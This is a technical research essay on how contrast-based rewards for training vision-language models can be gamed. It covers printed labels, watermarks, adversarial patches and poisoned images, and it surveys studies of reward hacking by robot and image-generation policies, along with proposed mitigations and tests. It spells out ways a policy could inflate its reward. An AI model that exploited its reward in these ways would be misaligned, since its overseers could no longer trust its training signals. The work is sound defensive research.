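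Reinforcement learning gives an attacker less control because the policy writes its own responses. According to *Backdoors in RLVR*, an attacker can only poison the prompts or the rewards. A contrast reward weakens this protection because the training program calculates part of the reward from the image. Someone who supplies images therefore gains some influence over the reward, even if they can't change the answer key or the training code.

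Users could also supply doctored images. ViDeR adapts a model on 20 unlabelled questions, so a single doctored image would make up 5% of the data, but it would probably have little effect on how the model handles other images. When Zhang and colleagues adapted InternVL3-1B on one question, its average accuracy rose from 47.9% to only 48.8%, whereas ten questions raised it to 61.1%. An attacker would probably need to control several of the 20 questions to change the model's general behaviour.

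ViDeR also seems fairly insensitive to which ordinary questions it is trained on. Across four random sets of 20 questions, its average accuracy varied only about a third as much as that of an earlier method based on agreement, though none of these sets contained planted features. More data didn't always help, as accuracy on a counting benchmark fell from 80.4% with 50 questions to 72.0% with 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have drifted towards wrong but popular counts, which would be self-reinforcing error without any attacker.

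### Whether relying on the feature pays

Whether a policy gets more reward by relying on a label than by looking at the object depends on the reward function. In the mug example, the label-reader got much more reward than the shape-reader under PAPO, but only slightly more under CED. However, an experiment with robots shows that the second premise is stronger than the argument requires.

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robots on rewards from a separate learned model that scores camera images against an instruction, so these aren't contrast rewards. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time, according to the simulator's own records, which the reward model couldn't see.

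| Training reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned reward | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a learned reward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on either learned reward made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, even as its success rate rose. The effect carried over to a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

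Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, with averages of 0.64 and 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Training favours a behaviour that scores above the attempts it replaces, even if another behaviour scores higher, so it can reinforce wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues derive this from a standard result about training with a drift penalty:

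share after training ∝ share before training × exp(reward / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The table applies the formula to the drawer task, with the simplification that every attempt of a given type receives that type's average score.

| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| β = 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| β = 0.05 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
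| β = 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

The row for β = 0.5 is close to the 27% and 25% that Luo and colleagues measured after training. With a weaker penalty, the best-scoring behaviour eventually takes over. In reality, scores vary within each type of behaviour, so strong optimisation can instead favour the type with the highest individual scores. In two runs where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise for the robot's controller, wrong-drawer failures took over and success fell.

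In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube beside a decoy. Luo and colleagues also used the rule to correctly predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the decoy more often. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

A contrast reward can therefore reinforce copying a label even if copying earns no more than reading the chart. If a policy mostly guesses from the question's wording, copying and reading could both score above its usual responses and become more common. They would compete mainly with each other only once guessing had become rare.

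Luo and colleagues also tried a correction that resembles a contrast. They scored each attempt under the real instruction and subtracted its score under an instruction that named the wrong object. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Their reward model could identify the kind of task, but its scores depended little on which drawer the instruction specified, and the subtraction didn't correct this.

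### Whether responses differ enough

GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same question. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows their standardised scores with these rewards, when a patch adds 0.5 to all four, and when it adds 0.5 to only the first.

| Response | Original reward | Score | Reward, all raised | Score | Reward, only A raised | Score |
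|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.7 | −1.34 | 0.7 | +0.51 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −1.52 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.45 | 1.1 | +0.45 | 0.6 | −0.17 |
| D | 0.8 | +1.34 | 1.3 | +1.34 | 0.8 | +1.18 |

A patch that raises every reward equally doesn't change what the policy learns. If the patch raises only A's reward, training switches from discouraging A to encouraging it, and now discourages C even though C's reward hasn't changed. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the scores unchanged, so an equal bonus for every response has no effect in ViDeR.

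Adversarial patches face a serious obstacle because the same model processes the same image for every response, so a patch that distorts the image encoder's output distorts it for all of them. Responses differ mainly in what they say. One might quote the label on a mug while another describes its handle, and training can favor one over the other. Readable words therefore seem more likely to satisfy the third premise than patches or watermarks, which a response has little reason to mention.

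The habit also has to appear before training can reward it. If 2% of responses quote the label, at least one response does so in about 10% of groups of five and 28% of groups of 16. If only 0.1% quote it, those figures fall to 0.5% and 1.6%.

PAPO's term is outside the standardised reward, so this cancellation doesn't protect it. Suppose a patch makes every response ten times as likely with the original image as with the masked one. The standardised scores stay the same, but PAPO's term, with a weight of 0.02, still pushes on every response with a strength of 0.18 under the printed formula, or 0.018 with the ratio inverted.

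Part of this push cancels because probabilities must add up to 1. Training can't make every response to the original image more likely, and equal upward pushes average out over many samples. But the term also makes the same responses less likely with the masked image, and that effect doesn't cancel. Over time, the policy could come to depend more on whatever the mask hides, including the patch, or learn to react to the mask itself. CPPO's loss has the same weakness for the responses it covers.

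### What correctness and the drift penalty can prevent

The correctness reward can discourage a policy from relying on features that lead to wrong answers, as it did with irrelevant passages in the search-agent experiment by Guo and colleagues. But it can't discourage the policy from relying on a label that names the right object.

The drift penalty is weaker than it looks, because the formula from the drawer task implies that a small difference in reward can have a large effect after enough training. Suppose 10% of responses rely on a mug's label and the rest on its shape, and relying on the label earns 0.02 more, as it did under CED. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the share relying on the label would eventually rise to 12%. That share would rise to 45% with a weight of 0.01, as in CPPO, and to almost 100% with a weight of 0.001, as in ViDeR.

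Real training would probably stop well short of these shares. ViDeR makes only two passes over its 20 questions, and GRPO's standardisation changes the scale of the rewards, so the same penalty weight can have a different effect. But whatever its weight, the penalty only limits how far the policy moves towards the higher-reward behaviour and doesn't reverse its direction. Luo and colleagues saw this in their robots, where wrong-object failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint.

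### Whether the feature has to recur

The fifth premise is easiest to satisfy if the attacker can also choose the images the model later receives. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a trigger during training and presents it again when the hidden behaviour would be useful. Without such an attacker, an optimised patch might never appear again.

Ordinary features recur more naturally than adversarial ones. If a service adapts to a user's own images, the same logos, stamps and page layouts would keep appearing in them. In ViDeR's experiments, the test set even includes the 20 questions used for adaptation.

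But a spurious feature can do harm even if it doesn't recur in use. A policy that has learned to diagnose disease from a hospital's watermark may miss the disease when a sick patient's scan lacks the watermark, or diagnose it in healthy patients if the hospital starts putting the watermark on every scan. Recurrence therefore matters for a planted trigger, but the harm from a spurious feature depends on whether its link with the right answer holds in use.

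An optimised patch also has to keep working while training changes the model. Some patches made for one model work on related ones, so a patch could plausibly still work after a short period of fine-tuning.

### Policies that shape the evidence

A policy that only answers questions about fixed images has to find misleading features that are already there. A robot can create such features by moving objects, as the drawer experiment shows. An image generator has even more freedom because it draws the picture that the reward model scores.

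In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several learned rewards. One predicts which images people prefer, another uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are present, and a third judges whether the image matches the prompt. The researchers also trained the generator on a combination of the first two. As with CriticHack, none of these is a contrast reward. Under every reward, the generator often produced distorted or duplicated objects, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

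Hong and colleagues then tested the rewards on 202 pairs of images, one with such flaws and one without. The preference model scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, just over half. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean one higher in 46, and scored the flawed one higher in 13.

These results suggest that the rewards mostly failed to penalise the flaws, rather than giving them higher scores. The generator may have produced them as a side effect of optimising for other things, such as bright colours or easily detected objects. On one benchmark, the average realism score even rose, from 0.36 before training to between 0.41 and 0.48 afterwards. Still, a generator has many ways to score well on a flawed visual reward. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes visual reward models in general as more prone to such exploitation.

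Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-3D*, do use a contrast reward, and their policy requests the evidence on which the program scores it. The policy answers questions about 3D scenes. It first writes a short search phrase and chooses one of four tools, which can list matching objects, give their coordinates, give their direction and distance from the viewer, or return a highlighted picture. After reading the result, it reasons and answers. For each response, the program calculates

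gain = (1/L) · [log p(correct answer | request, evidence) − log p(correct answer | request, placeholder)]

where L is the number of tokens in the correct answer and the placeholder is a fixed text that replaces the evidence. The program standardises the gain within each group, converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and adds it to the rewards for a correct answer and valid formatting.

This design blocks two obvious ways to game the reward. The program scores the known correct answer instead of the policy's own, so evidence that supports a wrong answer lowers the gain. Writing the answer into the request doesn't help the policy either, because the request is present in both calculations and would raise both probabilities.

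But the policy might benefit from a request that makes the correct answer less likely when the evidence is missing. If the probability of a one-word answer is 0.80 with the evidence and 0.40 without it, the gain is 0.69. If a vaguer request lowers the second probability to 0.10, the gain rises to 2.08, although the evidence is no more useful. Standardisation can also magnify tiny differences. If seven responses have a gain of 0.10 and one has 0.12, the program converts 0.10 to 0.41 and 0.12 to 0.93.

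When Hu and colleagues edited the returned evidence so that the correct answer changed, the trained policy's accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.9%, while accuracy for the model before reinforcement learning fell from 49.7% to 43.4%. Editing irrelevant evidence made almost no difference to either. These results are encouraging because the trained policy usually followed the evidence when it changed. However, the comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on correctness and formatting, so the improvement may not be due to the contrast-based reward.

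The comparison can also be fragile. When Hu and colleagues replaced the placeholder with the output of a different tool, the trained policy's overall score fell from 65.7 to 21.2, below the 58.1 it had before reinforcement learning. The policy may have learned to make requests that looked good only when compared with the alternative.

Tools that alter images could let a policy raise its score more directly. Zhang and colleagues note that some policies already call vision tools or run code that processes images. Suppose such a policy writes "mug" on a picture, which raises the probability of that answer from 0.70 to 0.95. If the probability is 0.40 when the program hides both the writing and the front of the mug, s rises from 0.56 to 0.87. However, the command that wrote the word normally stays in the response, so the policy could still read the word there when the writing on the picture is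 hidden, and the probability might hardly fall.

A crop leaves no such copy of the answer in the text. If the policy cropped to the front of the mug, it would remove the handle and rim, which otherwise keep the answer likely when the label disappears. The answer would then depend almost entirely on the label, so the contrast would be larger. Rezaei and colleagues warn of a related problem in methods that make a policy describe the image in a separate section before reasoning, where the policy can raise its reward by putting its final answer in the description.

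### Could sensitivity make a policy more robust?

Rezaei and colleagues argue that a policy trained for visual sensitivity with CPPO is "by construction, less likely to invent visual facts" when its images are noisy, partly hidden or adversarially altered.

CPPO rewards predictions that stay stable under mild changes to the image, which should help with slight noise. A policy that relies more on a chart should also have less need to guess its values. But the loss doesn't specify what the policy should output when part of the image is missing. It only pushes the prediction away from the prediction for the full image, so a policy can satisfy it by confidently making up a different number. The training images also don't include any optimised to fool the model.

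Rezaei and colleagues don't test the claim on adversarial images. They use the model before CPPO training to check how different alterations affect accuracy, and their benchmarks measure ordinary reasoning. They leave tests in realistic agent settings to future work.

Related methods offer some indirect evidence. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, compared three policies on damaged images. One used plain GRPO. The second used VPPO, which gives some tokens more weight according to a visual signal, much as PGPO does. The third used their own method, RECAP, which gives more credit to reasoning that leads up to moments when the model's attention returns to the image. These are the accuracies on HallusionBench:

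| Change to the image | GRPO (%) | VPPO (%) | RECAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| Strong random noise | 53.4 | 54.0 | 58.5 |
| Heavy compression | 53.9 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| 30% of patches replaced with grey | 52.1 | 53.2 | 59.0 |
| Small unrelated icon in a corner | 58.9 | 60.0 | 63.2 |

VPPO stayed more accurate than GRPO but lost more accuracy on damaged images, so its lead shrank from 1.4 points on intact images to between 0.6 and 1.1. RECAP lost less than GRPO, except under compression, where it lost slightly more. The icons are the closest of these changes to planted cues, but nobody optimised them to mislead the model, and they didn't suggest an answer.

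Kang and colleagues also found that RECAP sometimes focused on a conspicuous but irrelevant object, such as a clock in a question about the number of tables, and confidently gave a wrong answer. Such cases made up about 15% of its remaining errors. Without the same figure for GRPO, we can't tell whether RECAP's training made the problem worse.

*SSL4RL* (2025) found clearer benefits from rewards based on visual puzzles, such as working out how an image has been rotated. One of its models scored 72.1% on mildly altered images, compared with 66.8% for the untrained model, and another scored 64.4% on strongly altered images, compared with 59.6%. Learning to use images can therefore improve accuracy on altered ones, at least when the reward is based on a checkable answer.

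Resistance to deliberate attacks is harder to achieve. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on preferred and rejected responses improved on an earlier defence, but that both remained weak against strong attacks. It also reports that updating the image encoder while training the model to resist attacks lowered a captioning score under a strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1, although performance on clean images rose slightly. CPPO also updates its image encoder, which had less robustness to lose because it hadn't been specially hardened against attacks. Still, the paper's result shows that a model can improve on clean images while becoming less robust.

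Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied false text directly in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, but put it in the prompt instead of the image. They tested five models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. Captions suggesting a wrong answer substantially lowered the models' accuracy, and captions suggesting the right one raised it. The models relied on the supplied text even when they could have checked it against the image.

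Their results modestly support the view that better perception protects a model. The more probability a model gave the right answer from the image alone, the more likely it was to resist a false caption. This probability predicted resistance with a score between 0.64 and 0.73 across the five models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. However, models still abandoned many confident answers when given a false caption.

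Zhao and colleagues also trained their own policies from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO. In one run, they added a caption or the start of a line of reasoning to 40% of the questions about counting and spatial relations. Half of these additions were incorrect. Using only false captions could have taught the policy to distrust every caption. After training on the mixture, the policy was almost as accurate with false captions as without them, while false captions still greatly reduced the accuracy of policies trained without such examples. The training protected less well against false reasoning. When they combined it with a reward for answers that matched the policy's written reasoning, training became unstable and risked collapsing into shortcuts.

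## Changes to the reward and tests that reveal gaming

Zhao and colleagues' mixture of true and false captions penalised following every caption, but ordinary contrast rewards do not penalise following a printed label. Designers can make these rewards harder to game in several ways, but only the change in the bottom row of this table penalises a policy for relying on a cue that happened to be right in the original image.

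| Change | What it blocks | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness gate | Wrong answers that depend on a false label | True labels and watermarks | No contrast signal when every response is wrong |
| Matched control regions | General reactions to damage, and some cues outside the evidence region | Cues inside the evidence region | Someone must mark the evidence, and each region needs another pass |
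| Cap on the score | Huge scores from one copied word | Any cue strong enough to reach the cap | Strong and moderate dependence look alike |
| Scoring only the final answer | Quoting labels or deleting neutral words in the reasoning | Answers that rely on a label | Less credit for reading the image during the reasoning |
| Stability under harmless changes | Fragile noise | Readable words and sturdy patches | Extra passes, and a change may not be harmless for every question |
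| Edited images with a new right answer | Cues that the edit leaves in place | Cues that change along with the answer | Editing and checking every image |

### Gates, controls and caps

A correctness gate removes the contrast on questions the policy rarely answers correctly, where the contrast may be most useful. If the policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, 59% of groups of five responses contain no correct answer, and the gate blocks the contrast in all of them. CPPO's gate checks only whether a response beats its group's average, but the gate should also check the answer itself.

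A gated bonus can also have no effect. If every right response in a group receives the same bonus, GRPO's standardisation cancels it, as Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*.

Matched control regions, as in CED, can't detect a label inside the evidence region. For labels outside it, a designer could run a text detector and always place one control region over any text it finds. But on a chart, this would penalise the policy for reading the axis numbers, unless the evidence region included them.

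A cap reduces a cue's advantage but does not favour the evidence. In the mug example, the shape-reader's answer scored 0.31, the label-reader's 0.87 and the quoted label 4.50. A cap of 1 would cut the quoted label's advantage over the shape-reader's answer from about 15 to 1 to about 3 to 1. A cap of 0.3 would make all three scores equal, so the reward would not train the policy to prefer any of them.

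If only the final answer is scored, a policy could also earn more reward by leaving what it reads from the image out of its reasoning. The training program normally feeds the whole response back in with the altered image. If the reasoning already states that a bar reaches 40, the policy can copy "40" from its own text when the chart is hidden, so the contrast is close to zero. The program could delete the reasoning before scoring the answer, but it would then be testing the policy without the reasoning it normally has when it answers.

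### Pushing predictions apart or holding them together

CPPO rewards predictions that stay the same under mild changes to the image. But whether a change is mild depends on the question, since recolouring a chart changes the answer to "Which bar is red?" Tang and colleagues' method, SIVA-RL, instead measures how each change affects the policy's answers.

1. The policy writes five responses with the original image, and the usual algorithm (GRPO or DAPO) scores them.
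2. The program makes the PatchSwap image. It divides the picture into squares of 28 × 28 pixels and overwrites about 45% of them with squares from elsewhere in the picture, at least a quarter of the maximum distance away where possible.
3. A frozen copy of the policy answers the question four times with each image. R is its average score.
4. The program calculates the drop, Δ = R(original) − R(altered). It ignores the pair if R(original) is below 0.75 or if it can't extract an answer from the outputs.
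5. The drop determines two weights, each limited to between 0 and 1:

push = (Δ − 0.05) / 0.45

hold = 1 − Δ / 0.05

If the program scores each answer as simply right or wrong, the weights are:

| Right with original | Right with altered | Drop | Push apart | Hold together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
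| 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 4 | Any | Any | 0 | 0 |

6. The program feeds the five original responses back in with the altered image. For each token, ρ is its probability with the altered image divided by its probability with the original. D is the average of ρ − log ρ − 1 over the response, which is PAPO's estimate with the ratio the right way up.
7. The program adds two losses to the usual one, averaging each over the batch according to the weights:

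loss = usual loss + 0.005 · push · max(0.05 − D, 0) + 0.001 · hold · max(D − 0.01, 0)

One loss therefore pushes pairs with a large drop apart until D reaches 0.05, which corresponds to every token becoming about 28% less likely. The other pulls pairs without a drop together if D exceeds 0.01. Unlike PAPO's divergence, neither loss rewards widening the gap indefinitely.

Tang and colleagues intend ambiguous pairs to get little weight, but four right-or-wrong answers leave almost no room for ambiguity. Suppose the alteration makes no difference, and the policy answers a question correctly 80% of the time with either image. About 39% of the pairs that pass the check would still show a drop by chance, and the program would push those pairs apart.

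The method also offers only partial protection against a policy that reacts to the alteration itself. In these two losses, the program treats the probabilities with the original image as fixed, so the losses act directly on how the policy responds to swapped squares. The hold loss should discourage a general reaction, because it penalises a change in prediction when the answer survives. But if a policy already loses its answer on every swapped image, the hold loss would never apply, and the program would push all of the policy's pairs apart.

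The ablations, on a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO, suggest that most parts of the method help:

| Training | Average of nine benchmarks (%) | Counting benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.9 | 55.8 |
| With PatchSwap, no routing | 50.4 | 64.5 |
| Push apart, all-or-nothing weights | 51.4 | 65.1 |
| Push apart, graded weights | 51.8 | 71.6 |
| Graded weights after a warm-up | 52.6 | 71.8 |
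| Full method, including hold together | 53.9 | 75.2 |

Counting accounts for 36% of the total gain, although it is only one of nine benchmarks. During the warm-up, which is the first 200 of the 300 training steps, the program pushes every pair apart with a PAPO-style term and ignores the measured drop. Deciding by the drop also helped with other alterations, raising the average from 49.9% to 51.1% with random masks and from 48.6% to 53.2% with swaps that could come from neighbouring squares.

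### Penalising the same answer to a blank image

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProSR*, use the contrast only as a penalty. For each response in training on spatial questions, the policy writes another response with a blank image. The program records how uncertain the policy was at each token of both, stretches the two records to the same length, and scales each to add up to 1. If z and z′ are the results,

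similarity = 1 − ½ · Σ |z − z′|

The program penalises similarity above 0.4, but only when both responses give the same final answer. A similarity of 0.7 reduces the reward by 0.05 and a similarity of 1 reduces it by 0.10, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the answers differ, there is no penalty, so making the responses differ further does not increase the reward. Li and colleagues add this condition to avoid encouraging arbitrary differences.

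They tested the policies on 480 questions from the same sources as the training data:

| Training | Correct with a blank image | Same answer with and without the image | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked examples | 36.9% | 38.5% | 60.8% |
| Then GRPO | 53.5% | 57.9% | 64.0% |
| Then GRPO with the blank-image penalty | not reported | 43.8% | 67.1% |
| Then full ProSR | 32.1% | 33.8% | 69.3% |

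Full ProSR also penalises uncertainty that rises late in the reasoning. The GRPO row gives the before-and-after comparison missing from *Thinking with Deltas*. Here, training on correct answers made the model better at answering without the image, though it may partly have learned answers common in these sources.

The rule mainly blocks guessing from the question's wording. A policy that reads a planted label will usually change its answer when the label disappears, so it isn't penalised, and neither is a policy that looks at the object. ProSR improves on PAPO by giving the label-reading policy no bonus for a larger contrast, but it doesn't discourage reading the label. It can also penalise a well-grounded answer that matches the best guess from the question alone, such as four wheels for an ordinary car.

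### Training a model to ignore a cue

If designers know which cue a policy should ignore, they can add or change that cue and train the policy to keep its response the same. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with text in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the response. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO on pairs where it shouldn't.

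Their simplest method penalises differences between the model's next-word predictions for the two prompts. Another compares the average rewards, μ and μ′, that responses to the two prompts earn:

loss = ½ · (μ − μ′)²

Equal average rewards don't guarantee equal treatment, partly because the reward model may score the same response differently under each prompt. The most successful method therefore swaps the demographic words in the responses to one prompt and scores them under the other. Since both sets of responses are then scored under the same prompt, any remaining gap comes from what the model wrote.

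Plain GRPO increased the differences in treatment while making the responses more helpful. Every method slowed this increase, but none prevented it. Matching next-word predictions worked well on multiple-choice tests but much less well on open-ended responses, where the model still inserted short demographic phrases. This is a reason to check a vision-language model's written reasoning as well as its final answer.

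The image equivalent would score responses to an image of a labelled mug using an image of an unlabelled one. A response that quotes the label should then lose reward, because the label isn't in the second image. But the designer has to know about the cue and exempt questions that ask what the label says. Demir and colleagues found that restricting their methods to pairs where demographic information was marked irrelevant preserved the model's responses where it mattered.

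### Changing the right answer

Editing the evidence and leaving everything else alone avoids the need to know the cue. Suppose an editor turns the mug into a bowl but keeps the printed word "mug". The right answer changes to "bowl", and a reward can compare the probabilities of both answers on both images:

t = log p(mug | original) − log p(mug | edited) + log p(bowl | edited) − log p(bowl | original)

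In this invented example, the label-reader gives the printed word a probability of 0.95 and the other word 0.03. The shape-reader gives "mug" 0.95 and "bowl" 0.03 for the original image, and "mug" 0.05 and "bowl" 0.90 for the edited one.

| | Front hidden, score s | Object changed, label kept, score t | Object and label both changed, score t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-reader | 0.87 | 0 | 6.91 |
| Shape-reader | 0.31 | 6.35 | 6.35 |

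The middle column separates the two policies because the edit leaves the cue unchanged. A policy whose predictions depend on the image only through that cue gives the same probabilities for both images, so every difference between them is zero. This holds for any cue the edit leaves unchanged, even one nobody has noticed, such as a hospital's watermark. The right-hand column shows how the method fails if the editor also updates the label.

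The edit also makes it harder for a policy to raise its score just by recognising that an image has been altered. A policy that detects the edit can lower the probability of "mug", but it gets the rest of the score only if it names the new object.

Some existing methods keep most cues fixed. *STAR* (2026) has an image model redraw only the region that holds the evidence, then pastes that region back into the original picture, so a sticker elsewhere can't change. A label inside the region might change even though the image model is instructed to preserve unrelated details, so someone would need to check the redrawn region.

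Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, measured the cost of such edits. One model wrote the instruction, another edited the picture, and a checking model rejected pairs where the answer didn't clearly change or other things did. Of 5,079 candidates, 2,959 survived, or 58%. They used the pairs to train a student model to match both a teacher's predictions on each image and how those predictions change between the two images:

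| Four-billion-parameter model | Original right | Edited right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.0% | 79.5% | 47.6% |
| Matching predictions on each image | 72.7% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Also matching the change between images | 78.1% | 82.8% | 65.8% |

The trained model also did better on questions about things the edit hadn't changed. It got 73.6% of those pairs right, up from 59.9%, so it hadn't simply learned to change its answer whenever the image changed.

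However, the untrained model was 17.5 points more accurate on the edited images than on the originals. The edits may make the new answer unusually easy to see, or leave traces that a model can use. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a useful control, in which an image model also redraws the original scene without changing the answer, so that both pictures come from the same generator. The paper also reports that unambiguous edited images are hard to produce, partly because image generators seem to favour familiar arrangements.

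If a chart shows a value as both a bar and a printed number, and an editor raises the bar from 40 to 55 but leaves the "40" above it, the right answer is unclear. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) accepts an unchanged answer when enough unedited evidence still supports it, while *VisualFLIP* rejects any edit without a definite new answer. For training, the editor would have to change the bar and its number together but leave any planted label in place. Someone therefore still has to decide which text is evidence.

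Sun and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, but Du and colleagues used a simpler version to train a policy on videos. They mirrored a video or played it backwards, and used a text-only model to predict from the question whether the right answer would change. When the model predicted a change, the policy was rewarded for any answer other than the original one, and otherwise it was rewarded for keeping its answer.

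On pairs of videos with different right answers, a four-billion-parameter model got both right 45.4% of the time before training, 48.2% after GRPO and 54.8% after training with this method. GRPO with twice as many responses reached only 50.2%, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Without direct training on the altered videos, the method's score fell to 48.8%. The model also improved on videos with reordered segments, which it had never seen in training.

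The reward for giving any different answer can still be gamed, because a policy could recognise a reversed video and pick another option at random. Training on unaltered videos and on questions whose answers stay the same limits this but doesn't rule it out. The type of alteration also matters, because playing a video backwards leaves the cue from a static caption unchanged, whereas mirroring the video also mirrors the caption.

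### Using a model to judge the image

A designer could drop the contrast and have another vision-language model check the response against the image. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) splits the reasoning into sentences, sets aside those that make no visual claim, and has a judge mark the rest as correct or incorrect. Repeated claims count as incorrect, so the policy can't raise this score by repeating a true observation. It also gains nothing from reacting to masks, because there are no masked images.

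If an image shows a mug labeled "bowl", then "The label reads 'bowl'" is an accurate visual claim. A judge that checks claims one at a time could approve that sentence even if it leads the response to the wrong answer, because the judge only tests whether each claim is true, not whether the claims justify the answer.

*MJ1* (2026) trains a judge with an additional consistency reward meant to make it use the image. The paper acknowledges that visual grounding is sufficient for a high reward but not strictly necessary. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that altered images can also mislead such judges.

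### A proposed test with planted cues

The following proposed test would directly measure whether a contrast reward favours a planted cue and whether training on that reward makes a policy follow the cue more often.

Researchers would collect 200 images of easily recognised objects that are not in the training data, and write a four-option question about each. Every image gets three versions:

- **No cue:** a blank sticker.
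- **True cue:** the same sticker with the object's name.
- **False cue:** the same sticker with one of the wrong options.

The blank sticker covers as much of the picture as the sticker with the word, so the versions differ in the word. Half of the stickers should be on the object and half beside it, because CED treats the two positions differently.

Before training, the researchers would write two responses of equal length for each true-cue image. Both give the right answer, but one cites the label and the other cites the object's shape. They would then score both with the actual training code. If the reward has no preference, the label response should win on about half of the images. With 200 images, the standard error of a rate near 50% is

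√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points

If the label response wins on 128 of 200 images (64%), that is about four standard errors above 50% and strong evidence that the reward favours the cue. A rate of 54% could easily be chance. On the false-cue images, the researchers would check how often the wrong answer on the label receives a higher reward than the right one.

A rate near 50% doesn't mean the reward is safe, because label-reading only has to earn more than the policy's usual responses, as in the drawer task, so the researchers should also score a sample of those. If a reward scores only the final answer, the two written responses may earn almost the same, which makes the comparison during training more important.

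For that comparison, the researchers would train one policy with the contrast and another with only the correctness reward, from the same starting model and on the same data. At each checkpoint, they would measure accuracy on all three versions. They should split wrong answers to false-cue images into those that match the label and all others, much as *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) separates answers that follow a model's prior expectations from other errors.

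These invented results show how to read the test:

| Policy | No cue | True cue | False cue | Chose the false word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 88% | 62% | 30% |
| Correctness reward only | 86% | 92% | 70% | 24% |
| With contrast, outcome A | 86% | 97% | 52% | 44% |
| With contrast, outcome B | 90% | 93% | 82% | 13% |

Outcome A would be evidence of gaming, especially if the contrast reward rose during training. The policy recognises objects no better than the one trained on correctness alone, but it follows labels much more often. Its accuracy on false-cue images is 18 points lower, with a standard error of about 4.8 points for that difference, assuming the two results are independent. Outcome B would be evidence against gaming, because the policy improved without labels and became harder to mislead.

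Other results would be less clear. If both policies followed false labels more often by the same amount, the contrast would not be the cause. If only the true-cue accuracy rose, the policy might only have become better at reading. The researchers could check this by also asking the policy what word is on the sticker. The answers would also show whether a policy that resists false labels has stopped reading text.

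With 200 images, a five-point difference between two policies that score near 50% is only about one standard error, and halving that error would take 800 images. If the researchers check ten checkpoints, the chance that at least one differs by two standard errors through luck could be as high as 40%, so they should choose the deciding checkpoint in advance. They should also repeat the training several times, because the standard error covers the choice of images but not the differences between training runs.

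The scoring is worth repeating at every checkpoint because a policy's reliance on a cue can change. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *DynaCF*, where they trained text-based reward models and gave less weight to examples whose scores depended on surface features such as formatting. Accuracy fell from 69.0% to 66.4% when they measured that dependence only before training, but rose to 73.1% when they measured it throughout training.

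If ordinary training images contain few labels, a result against gaming would be little evidence about data that contain many. The researchers could do another pair of runs on a training set with true labels on a fifth of its images, which would give the policy a cue that is always right. The same design works with adversarial patches and watermarks instead of words. The researchers could also check whether the policy reacts to masks by blacking out an irrelevant part of each no-cue image and measuring whether this lowers the probability of the right answer more than it did before training.
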